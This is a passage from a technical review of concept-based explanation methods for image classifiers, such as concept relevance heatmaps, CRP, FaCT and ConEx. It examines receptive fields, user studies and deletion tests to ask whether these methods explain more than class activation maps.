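As before, the full sum also includes a correction and a remainder.

For a photograph that a ResNet-18 recognised as a baseball field, the logit was 19.7, the reference logit was 0.0003 and the remainder was 0.28. The batter's box and the stadium contributed most, together with the absence of a train and of a forest road. Despite the small remainder, the correction reversed the sign of the total contribution for eight of the concepts shown, including sky, wall and train. The maps leave out the correction, so for these concepts the map and the total contribution have opposite signs.

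Doumanoglou and colleagues derive the formula, which contains the class weights **w**, only for the last layer before averaging. At an earlier layer, no fixed vector can replace **w**. One could still obtain an exact sum with integrated gradients, a technique that moves the features in a straight line from the reference to their actual values and averages the gradients along the way. Each concept's contribution would be the dot product of these averages with its share of the change in the features. But the contributions would depend on the choice of reference and path, and would not generally equal the effect of deleting a concept.

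### Sixteen concepts in a deepfake detector

In July 2026, Vanian and colleagues applied EDDP to an earlier layer of Xception, a convolutional network they used to detect faked faces. They chose the 12th block, which is followed by more convolutional layers. About 25 directions were needed to capture 90% of the variation in the features there, whereas by the later layers the features have largely collapsed towards a single real-or-fake decision. The layer where the maps would be exact therefore had fewer separate concepts to find. The researchers tried between 12 and 24 concepts and settled on 16.

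They tested the concepts by transplanting them from one image to another. They split each image's features into a base, with every detector at its threshold, and the amounts of the 16 concepts. Then they combined the base of one image with the concept amounts of the other. In 87.34% of cases, the network made the same prediction for the result as for the image that supplied the concepts.

This suggests that the 16 directions together carry most of the information the detector uses, but the figure should be compared with a baseline. About 78% of the test images were fake. If the researchers drew the pairs at random, two images would have the same label about 66% of the time even if the transplant did nothing, and a procedure that always produced "fake" would match about 78% of the time. The test also cannot show that the individual concepts are the right ones, because any 16 directions spanning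 the same space would do equally well.

In a second test, the researchers took images that the detector had misclassified and added or removed concepts to push the prediction towards the correct answer. This corrected the prediction for 99.8% of the images. The concepts clearly affect the output, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose each change, and with only two classes a strong enough push in the right direction will correct any error. Random directions would have made a useful control. Doumanoglou and colleagues included such a control in their chess experiment, where removing a random direction instead of the watermark's left accuracy unchanged in nine out of ten trials.

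A concept's influence on the output is not enough, because the concept may never be detected in the images. Adding one of the 16 concepts pushed predictions strongly and consistently towards "real", with a sensitivity score of 0.98 out of 1, but its detector found it in none of the training or test images.

Neither test checks the contribution maps, because both measure only the prediction for the whole image. Vanian and colleagues note that the maps for "fake eyes" and "fake mouth" are concentrated around the eyes and mouth, and take this to confirm that the detector responds to artefacts there. But in the original formula, the pattern of a map comes entirely from the concept's detector, and the class affects only the map's sign and scale. The map would be just as concentrated if the later layers did not use that part of the face.

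The paper refers to the original definition of the maps without explaining how it applies to the 12th block. If the maps use one coefficient per concept for the whole grid, they have the same weakness as Grad-CAM. A direct test would be to remove one concept from one cell, run the remaining layers and compare the change in the logit with the value on the map.

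## Do the highlighted pixels show where the evidence lies?

The 49 contributions on a concept relevance heatmap add up exactly, but each belongs to a cell of the feature map, not to the 32 × 32 pixels drawn beneath it. A bright cell over the police van's front wheel may get part of its value from the livery, the road or a second vehicle at the edge of the photograph. The completeness relation cannot show this, because it only involves numbers the network has already computed from the pixels.

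### How much of the image reaches one cell

A cell's theoretical receptive field is the area of the image that some chain of filters connects to it. Every layer with filters wider than one position enlarges this area:

$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+(k-1)\,s$$

Here *R* is the width of the field in pixels, *k* is the width of the filter, and *s* is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the grid over which the filter slides. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters on a full-size grid give widths of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 pixels wide, and a pooling layer widens the field to 11. The other layers form four groups, called stages. In PyTorch's version of the network, the formula gives these widths:

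| Stage | Grid | Distance between cells | Width of theoretical receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 91 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 267 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 427 pixels |

*Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, about 425 × 425 pixels. The documentation for *receptive field*, software for such calculations by Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), lists 483 pixels for a version that halves the grid slightly earlier in each stage. Their paper *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains the mathematics.

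Both figures are about twice the width of a 224-pixel photograph. In PyTorch's version, 36 of the 49 cells can respond to every pixel, and even the most restricted cell, in the top-left corner, can respond to 91% of them. The middle of a cell's receptive field also lies at the top-left corner of its square, rather than at the centre, because of how PyTorch pads the edges of each grid. Enlargement with half-pixel centres preserves the averages but draws each value about 16 pixels below and to the right of the middle of the field.

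Most of this large area has little influence. A pixel near the middle of the field reaches the cell by many routes through the filters, while a pixel at the edge has very few. In one dimension, with three layers of filters three positions wide, the seven pixels in the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. As the number of layers grows, this pattern approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) call the area with substantial influence the effective receptive field. They found that it has a Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. To measure it, researchers calculate how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the cell, and combine the results over many images.

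*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports such a measurement for a ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The standard deviation of the bell grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, while the distance between cells doubled. The fields of neighbouring cells therefore overlap at least as much in the last stage as in the first.

We can roughly estimate the width of the bell by assuming that every filter weights its inputs equally and that the network has no shortcuts around its layers. The bell in the last stage would then have a standard deviation of about 51 pixels, and only about 6% of the influence on a cell would come from its own square. The shortcuts in a real ResNet-50 narrow the bell, and training changes it too, but a cell's square is unlikely to supply most of its evidence.

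The effective receptive field is also an average, so in a particular photograph a distant object may strongly affect a cell even if pixels at that distance usually matter little.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Prototype networks let us test how much distant pixels matter. ProtoPNet, a well-known example, learns a set of feature vectors for each class, called prototypical parts. It compares every cell of an image with each part, keeps the highest similarity for each part, and computes the class scores from these values. To show what matched, it enlarges the similarity map to image size, as with a concept heatmap, and draws a box around the highest 10% of values.

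Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether these boxes contain the evidence, using CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For each test photograph, they took the part with the strongest match and searched, in 40 small steps, for changes to pixels outside its box that would weaken the match. If all the evidence lay inside the box, neither the box nor the strength of the match would change.

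In the table, a box shift of 0% means the new box coincides with the old one, and 100% means the two do not overlap. The last column gives accuracy on the original photographs and then on the altered ones.

| Model | Box shift | Fall in activation | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, then 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5%, then 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6%, then 75.8% |
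| TesNet, retrained | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6%, then 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8%, then 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, then 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5%, then 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9%, then 78.0% |

All these models used a ResNet-34. When the researchers rebuilt ProtoPNet on VGG16, the activation fell by only 7.0% and the box shifted by 17.9%. They attribute the improvement to VGG16's narrower receptive field, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

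Retraining combined two techniques. The first hides random rectangles of the training images behind noise or grey. The second passes each image through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This extra pass lengthened training by about 40%. ProtoPNet improved most, without losing accuracy on unaltered photographs. Hiding rectangles was enough for TesNet, while ProtoPool's boxes still moved almost as much as before.

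The same basic problem applies to concept relevance heatmaps, which enlarge a coarse grid from the same kind of network. Their sums would be exact for both the original photograph and the altered one, even if the bright patch had moved. It is harder to say how large the effect would be, because the search was designed to find the most damaging changes, and ordinary variation in the background would probably do less harm.

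ProtoPNet's similarity measure also makes it fragile. The measure rises steeply as the distance between two vectors approaches zero, so a small change to a well-matched feature vector can lower it sharply. TesNet instead projects the feature vector onto the prototype. When Sacha and colleagues trained TesNet without the special terms in its training objective, the activation fell by only about 2%, so they suspect that the projection makes it robust. MCD and IBD also rely on projections, which makes TesNet's 3.4% a better guide to them than ProtoPNet's 23.7%. But TesNet's box still moved by 16%. A multi-dimensional concept's contribution can also add up large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, in which case a small change in the features could change the contribution by a large percentage.

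One could run the test directly on a relevance heatmap by altering only the pixels outside the bright patch, recomputing the map and comparing the values. A simpler version is to cover everything outside the patch with grey and check whether the patch stays bright, although a large grey area is unlike anything in the training images.

### Accurate concepts in the wrong place

Smaller receptive fields would keep distant pixels from affecting a cell, but they would not ensure that a concept called "tail" responds to tails. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using concept bottleneck models, which classify an image from its concept scores.

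The usual training labels for these models on CUB cover 112 concepts, such as the colour of a wing. Every photograph of a species gets the same labels, even photographs where the wing is hidden. The labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore score highly on the concepts by recognising the species, without using the wing.

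The researchers limited what each cell could respond to by replacing ResNet-50 with BagNets, similar networks in which each cell depends only on a small image patch of known size. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

| Network | Patch behind each cell | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
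| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, classifiers given the annotators' records of the concepts in each photograph reached at most 37.5%. The ResNet-50's concept scores contained much more information about the species than these records did, and most of it disappeared when the cells could no longer use information from the wider image. Changing the network may have had other effects too, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. Very small patches also have a drawback, since a shape or pattern may not fit into 9 pixels.

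With BagNet-33, each concept score can be traced to one patch, and the patch's position compared with the body parts that annotators marked. A patch counted as a hit if its distance from the right part was within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. The test covered only concepts that were visible and correctly predicted. With the usual species-wide labels, the hit rate was 80% for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The model was predicting body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels for each photograph, the rates were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

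Blurring parts of the photographs showed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes extra information to the classifier alongside its concept scores, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept scores by just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

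These models learned their concepts from labels for whole images, which makes them more prone to such substitutions than IBD. IBD's detectors learn from outlines, so a cell counts as an example of "wheel" only if it lies on a wheel. But a detector trained this way can still use the car around the wheel, because the cell's features contain information about it. A large receptive field also hides the substitution. In BagNet-33, a "tail" score that comes from the head produces a bright patch on the head, so the mistake is visible. In a ResNet-50, the bright cell could lie on the tail while much of its evidence came from the head.

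Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, tried to train a concept bottleneck model to locate concepts correctly. The model computes a map for each concept with a layer that processes every cell separately, and combines these maps with concept scores for the whole image. An extra training term favours sparse maps. The results were mixed on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlines of 18 attributes. The overlap between the concept maps and the true outlines was 16.2%, slightly below the best rival's 17.1%. SL-CBM led by 44.6% to 39.3% on a second measure, which is higher when more of the highlighted area lies inside the outline. Both measures also take classification accuracy into account.

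SL-CBM's maps were thus more compact but covered less of the area they should have. The main experiment also used a vision transformer, in which every cell can receive information from the whole image before the map is computed. Neither the outlines nor the sparsity term tests where that information came from. Encouragingly, replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones for the bird photographs improved SL-CBM's classifications but worsened those of its two rivals.

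### Following relevance back to the pixels

Instead of enlarging the grid, one can trace a cell's contribution through the earlier layers to the pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, do this one concept at a time. Their method, abbreviated CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and works backwards. If unit *j* of a layer has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule gives input *i* the share

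$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what input *i* added to the unit's sum and $z_j$ is the whole sum. The shares add up to $R_j$. Each input then collects its shares from all the units it feeds, and the process repeats in the layer below. This is the conservation rule: the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance adds up to the logit.

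CRP extends LRP by setting the relevance of every channel at a chosen layer to zero, except the one that represents the concept, before continuing down to the pixels. Summing the resulting map gives the concept's total contribution, and summing over one region gives its contribution from that region. The maps for all channels in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

In a network that ends in averaging and one linear layer, CRP's relevance at the last feature map matches the simplest concept relevance heatmap, with one channel per concept. The two methods differ only in how they get from there to the pixels. In principle, CRP's approach could also work with MCD's concepts, by multiplying each channel of a concept's part by that channel's class weight and propagating the products. However, two concepts can have opposite values in a channel that is zero in the actual features, and the propagation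 rule then has no output to trace back.

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine why a VGG16 recognised a photograph of a safe. The ordinary LRP map was bright in a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. CRP showed that channel 361, one of those involved, also responded to watermarks in other classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "screw". It responded to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web too, so removing it could harm legitimate predictions. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they found that the watermark had helped the network, but the network could still recognise the safe without it.

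CRP's maps depend on the propagation rule. Suppose a unit has relevance 4, and one input contributed 6 to it and another contributed −2. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 6 and −2. A common alternative ignores negative contributions and gives them 4 and 0. Both results add up to 4, but only the first shows evidence against the class. Conservation therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule, just as completeness gives no reason to prefer one list of concepts over another.

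The basic rule can also be unstable. If the inputs are 5 and −4.9, dividing by their sum of 0.1 turns a relevance of 1 into 50 and −49. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator, which makes the result somewhat less exact. Researchers usually use different rules for different layers, so the description of a CRP map should list them.

Locating a concept more accurately also does not show what it means. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) note that experts still have to name CRP's concepts by hand, and they use a language model to do this instead. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, the language model named one concept "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but the map highlighted the French fries. The language model wrote that fries often accompany cheeseburgers. This is plausible, but the map shows only that the channel responded to the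 fries and supported the class.

The generated text can also make an explanation seem more complete than it is. The text for a photograph of a lizard lists "lizards" at 40.62%, green leaves or stems at 21.29%, and three other concepts. The five shares add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of the relevance of the five selected channels, not of the whole prediction.

### Networks whose pixel contributions add up

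FaCT, the modified classifier that rebuilds its features from concepts, avoids the choice of rules by using a different kind of network. It consists of B-cos layers, whose units compute

$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,|\cos(\hat{\mathbf{w}},\mathbf{x})|^{B-1}$$

where **x** is the input, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a weight vector of length one, and *B* is a fixed number greater than 1. The second factor shrinks the output unless the weights and the input point the same way. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the input, which makes the resulting maps easier to read. For a given image, the second factor is just a number, so a stack of these bias-free layers acts as one matrix, and the contributions of the inputs add up to the output.

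Between two of these layers, FaCT places a sparse autoencoder, which describes the feature vector at each cell with a few of its 8,192 or 16,384 concepts (at most 8, 16 or 32 in most of the models). The autoencoder has no biases either, and its ReLU multiplies each value by one or zero. As a result, the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to a concept's activation, and the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the logit. Combining the two sums gives a map of how much each pixel contributed to the logit through a given concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that these maps looked the same as maps of the concept's activation, so their illustrations show activation.

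A pixel's contribution still doesn't equal the change in output from deleting that pixel, because the matrix itself depends on the image. Suppose a unit has *B* = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero reduces the weighted sum to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output becomes 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. The output drops by 3.92, although the second input's contribution was 3.2. FaCT therefore shows exactly how the network computed this output, but it doesn't predict the output for a different image.

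On ImageNet, adding the concepts lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos network without them. This comparison does not include any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of a conventional one. Running time barely changed. A DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without the concepts and at most 112 with them.

To test the concept contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important and measured how quickly the logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster when FaCT's contributions set the order than when either of two standard estimates of importance did, one based on gradients and the other on random deletions (Sobol indices). The Sobol estimate was at a disadvantage because the large number of concepts limited the researchers to 4 rounds of random deletions instead of the usual 32. Even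 4 rounds took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

In the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse suddenly. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect they represent average features. FaCT's ranking was still better when they protected these concepts from deletion. But a concept that is always present does little to explain why one photograph is classified as a bus and another as a fire engine, even if it contributes a lot to the logit.

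The researchers also measured whether each concept picks out similar things in different images. They averaged the features of the vision model DINOv2 over the pixels that a concept highlighted, compared these averages between images, and subtracted the score for random highlighting. Single channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09, while FaCT's concepts scored 0.37. This is a large gain in consistency, but a concept that always highlights birds' heads could still have the wrong name.

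In a study, 38 participants rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5, based on ten images per concept. They rated FaCT's concepts well above single channels. Some participants rated concepts with pixel maps, and others rated the same concepts without them. The maps helped most in the early layers, where they raised ratings by about half a point on average. The largest gain was 3 points, for a concept that responded to backgrounds. This analysis focused on concepts rated 2.5 or less without the map. Some of these had probably received low ratings by chance and would have scored higher in a second group even without the maps, so the half-point gain may be an overestimate.

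All these results required a B-cos network, so FaCT cannot explain an ordinary ResNet-50 that is already in use. CRP can explain such a network if the user accepts a choice of propagation rules.

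## Do concept heatmaps explain more than a class activation map?

The concept relevance heatmaps and the remainder add up to the class activation map, but they can't be recovered from that sum alone. For the police van, five concepts and a remainder give six numbers in each of the 49 cells, and the class activation map keeps only their total. A split along random directions would also give six numbers per cell, so having more numbers doesn't show that the concept heatmaps explain more. That depends on whether people learn more from them and whether they predict what happens when someone removes a concept from a photograph.

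### Evidence that cancels out

The class map loses the most information where evidence for a class cancels evidence against it. In the toy photographs of stripes and ladders, one cell contained a stripe worth 2 and a ladder worth −2, while another cell was empty. The class map was correctly zero at both, since neither cell changed the logit. But removing the ladder would raise the first cell's score by 2 and leave the second cell's score at zero, a difference that can be predicted from the concept maps but not from the class map.

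Achtibat and colleagues found a similar opposition in a VGG16. Four channels in one of its later layers responded to keys and buttons, partly in the same places. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", the channel for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth had almost no effect. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs of these contributions were almost reversed. A single map for the class adds the contributions up, so it can show the buttons' net effect but not that some of their features pointed to a different class.

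In the police van photograph, all five concepts, including "building", raised the logit, and only the remainder lowered it. The remainder lay mainly in the background. Wherever it overlapped with "building", a class activation map would show only the difference between the two, so a reader might never learn that the building counted in favour of "police van". Someone checking the classifier would want to know this, because a building is not part of a van. Vielhaben and colleagues also found that windows and livery together formed the most relevant concept, both in this photograph and for the class as a whole, which a map of one photograph cannot show.

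However, the choice of concepts alone can produce a cancellation. Suppose a class has the weights (1, 0), so that stripes affect its score and windows don't, and a cell has the features (0, 0.8), which are windows alone. The class map is zero there because the cell has no stripes. With the list from the earlier worked example, stripes (1, 0) and striped windows (0.6, 0.8), MCD describes the cell as one unit of striped windows minus 0.6 units of stripes. The maps then show 0.6 for striped windows and −0.6 for stripes, as if the cell contained evidence both for and against the class. With plain windows on the list instead of striped ones, both maps are zero.

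For single directions, the negative amount of stripes reveals the problem, but a subspace with dozens of dimensions has no single amount to check. It is safer to edit the photograph, for example by painting over the ladder, and see whether the score rises.

### What crowd workers found reasonable

Zhou and colleagues tested IBD with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all trained to recognise scenes such as a locker room or a galley. Workers saw two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable.

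In the first study, both robots were the same network with different explanation methods. The study compared IBD with CAM, Grad-CAM, and Network Dissection, which names each channel after the labelled concept it matches best. At least 40 workers made 200 ratings for each network and pair of methods. On average, they rated IBD's explanations as more reasonable than those of the other three methods on every network.

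But the workers saw each heatmap only as a mask over its top 20% of pixels, which showed neither the size nor the sign of the contributions. Concepts that contributed 3% and 20% of the score got masks of the same size, and the workers could not see evidence against the class. The study therefore tested whether people prefer several named places to one unnamed place, not whether they benefit from seeing positive and negative contributions cancel.

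The explanations that named concepts had up to four masks, while CAM and Grad-CAM had one. One worker preferred IBD because it provided "more pictures and details", and another preferred CAM because it was simpler. The comparison with Network Dissection is fairer in this respect because both methods gave names and several masks. IBD's advantage there suggests that directions fitted to labelled concepts give more sensible explanations than single channels. To separate the effect of the names from that of the decomposition, the study would have needed another condition, such as a class activation map with the names of the objects in its bright area.

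"Reasonable" is also a problematic standard because people give higher ratings to explanations that match what they expect in the scene. If a network recognises locker rooms by a watermark, a correct explanation will look unreasonable, and an incorrect one that lists lockers and benches will look better.

The second study was closer to a practical use. Both robots used the same explanation method, but one was ResNet-50 and the other was a different network that had made the same prediction. Workers judged from one photograph which robot was more reasonable. With IBD, they tended to favour ResNet-50 over AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18. As a control, Zhou and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a mirror image of itself, and most workers rated the two as equal. IBD did better than CAM in this study, but only about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better.

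CAM and Grad-CAM give the same pattern on both ResNets, because these networks end in averaging and one linear layer. Any difference between the two methods in the comparison of ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 should therefore be due to chance, and only AlexNet and VGG16 could produce a real difference. Grad-CAM, which also uses no concepts, did nearly as well as IBD, so IBD's lead over CAM is weaker evidence that concepts help than it seems.

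The workers may also have been judging IBD's concept detectors, which were least accurate on AlexNet's features and most accurate on ResNet-50's. A worker who sees an odd concept name will distrust the robot. That distrust partly reflects the quality of the network's features, but not necessarily how the network reached its decision.

### Tasks with a right answer

Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They showed participants a photograph with such a border and an explanation, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction, a question with a correct answer. They assigned 25 people from Mechanical Turk to each of five explanation methods: their own concept relevance propagation (CRP), Grad-CAM, LRP, SHAP and integrated gradients.

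The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the methods. Guessing would score 50% in each column.

| Method | Border had an influence | Border had no influence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

CRP's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. The task seems to suit a class map, because a border occupies its own part of the image and a map of locations could in principle reveal its influence. A class map should have more trouble with a property such as colour, which occupies the same part of the image as the object's shape and texture.

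The comparison leaves some doubt about what helped. Only the CRP group saw example images for each concept. VGG16 also has several layers after its last feature map, so Grad-CAM's maps can misrepresent how the network used each cell. A class activation map in a network that ends in averaging would avoid this problem. The participants also knew which flaw to look for. Discovering an unknown flaw is harder, and Achtibat and colleagues leave that test to later work.

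Participants' confidence and clarity ratings were poor indicators of how well they performed. Those who saw integrated gradients performed at about chance level but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. Participants rated integrated gradients and LRP the clearest and CRP the least clear. This is another reason not to rely on ratings such as those in the IBD study.

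De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, asked a similar question but used GPT-5, a language model that can interpret images, as the judge. Their method, Visual-TCAV, defines a concept by example images that the user supplies, maps where the concept is present, and estimates how much it contributed to a class. The researchers trained small networks to tell cucumbers, taxis and zebras apart, one on ordinary photographs and another only on photographs with a coloured letter tag for the class. Tests with the wrong tags confirmed that the second network relied mainly on the tag to identify cucumbers and taxis.

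GPT-5 looked at explanations of 60 photographs for each network and judged whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right 98.3% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.7% with Grad-CAM and 65.8% with integrated gradients. These networks average their last feature map, so if a single linear layer follows the averaging, Grad-CAM's map has the same pattern as a class activation map.

The gap exaggerates the benefit of concepts. With Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 received a separate map and a numerical score for each of the two candidates, so it could pick the higher score. With Grad-CAM, it had to infer the answer from one map. It also answered "don't know" for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps, which counted as wrong. When it chose a candidate, it was right about 84% of the time. A result with a language model may not hold for people, although De Santis and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in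 which maps without concepts also misled people.

Concepts have a clearer advantage when two properties occupy the same part of an image. A class activation map for "golf ball" highlights the ball whether the network used its dimples or its round shape, while Visual-TCAV scores each property separately. In another example, a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the score. A class activation map that highlighted the animal's body could not have shown this.

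In the tag experiment, the network trained only on tagged photographs learned to classify any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no credit, and Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the whole image. Neither method could show that the network was relying on the absence of the other two tags.

### Can people tell MCD's concepts apart?

A concept map helps only if the reader can tell what the concept is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 58 people could do this, using the matching task from the ICE study with five candidates from the same class. Participants also described each concept they recognised in one or two words. The study compared MCD with ConEx (the researchers' own method) and ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups them, on five ImageNet classes.

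| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the matching concept | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Found the concept recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Participants thought they recognised most of MCD's concepts but usually failed to match them. Their descriptions of two different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. If readers can't distinguish the concepts, they may learn little more from five separate maps than from the class map.

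ConEx had an advantage because its concepts start from short phrases such as "yellow beak", while MCD's are clusters of features. Participants could pick up to three candidates or none, so the scores have no simple chance level for comparison. The study had no condition with a class activation map, so it cannot show that any of the three methods explains more than a class activation map does.

A recognisable concept name can also be wrong. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested concept bottleneck models built on existing classifiers, using photographs of birds. The concepts that the models ranked as most important were often missing from the photograph. When a concept was present, its map often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues attribute this partly to concepts that naturally occur together,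 which are hard for a detector to separate. These models use a new classifier trained on the concept scores, so the findings about ranking do not apply directly to IBD. But their maps, like IBD's, combine the channels using a detector's weights. If a map for "red wing" covers the whole bird, it adds only a name, which may be wrong, to the class activation map.

### Deleting concepts from the image

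Deletion tests check a heatmap without relying on people's opinions. If the map correctly identifies what a classifier used, removing that part of the image should change the prediction. Vielhaben and colleagues divided each photograph into regions, one for each concept, and deleted them in order of relevance. They filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, which extends the surrounding picture into the hole and produces a more natural image than a grey patch would. After each deletion, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the share of pixels removed. The test covered ten ImageNet classes.

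With the two methods that required orthogonal concepts, accuracy fell after the first deletion and then levelled off, so only one concept mattered. Accuracy fell faster with MCD's usual clustering than with the other two methods, k-means and ACE. ACE was at a disadvantage because it has no relevance score for individual images, so its deletions followed a ranking for the whole class.

Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a steep fall is not enough to make a set of concepts good. A single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest fall, because deleting it would remove everything that identifies the class, but it would explain no more than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore look for a steep fall spread over several concepts, which makes the result partly a matter of judgement.

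The test did not include the class activation map (CAM), which would have been hard to beat. If we set the feature vectors in a fixed number of cells to zero, the logit drops most when we choose the cells with the highest scores, which are the brightest cells on the CAM. No way of grouping the cells into concepts can produce a larger drop. Suppose four cells have scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and wheels occupy the first and third. Deleting the wheels removes 6 from the total, while deleting the two brightest cells removes 9.

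Deleting pixels is less exact, since each cell responds to a large part of the image and accuracy also depends on the other classes. But it has the same bias toward class maps, because it tests whether a map has found the right places, which is what a class map does best. A concept map's strength is predicting what would happen if the livery disappeared but the side of the van stayed. Testing that requires photographs edited so that only the livery changes.

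De Santis and colleagues avoided the problem by deleting concepts from the features. They gradually removed the part of each feature vector along a concept's direction and recorded the class logit. For a ResNet-50 and its ImageNet classes, the logit averaged 14.2 during the deletion of the concept that Visual-TCAV had ranked first, 18.4 for the second and 18.9 for the third. The ranking was therefore right on average, though a random ranking of three concepts would be right one time in six. MCD's heatmaps would pass this test automatically, because each contribution equals the drop in the logit from such a deletion.

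### Does ConEx beat the class map?

Elisha and colleagues directly compared a map built from concepts with maps that use none. In their method, ConEx, a language model lists visual attributes for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. Each concept's direction is the average features of its segments minus the average features of segments showing other concepts. ConEx then multiplies a map of where each concept is present by a relevance map from LRP, weights each concept, and adds the results into one map.

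The researchers tested the final map in several ways. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in order from the brightest on the map to the dimmest, and a low score means the prediction collapsed quickly. In the insertion test, they added pixels back in the same order, and a high score is better. They also measured how well the map overlapped with the object's outline. The last three rows of the table come from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and tails. All the figures are for ResNet-50. The method Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) does not use concepts.

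| Test | Grad-CAM | IIA | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion on ImageNet (higher is better) | 54.81 | 58.03 | 59.11 |
| Deletion on ImageNet (lower is better) | 12.74 | 9.53 | 8.49 |
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| FunnyBirds: finds all the important parts | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| FunnyBirds: ranks parts by their effect | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| FunnyBirds: distinguishes between classes | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

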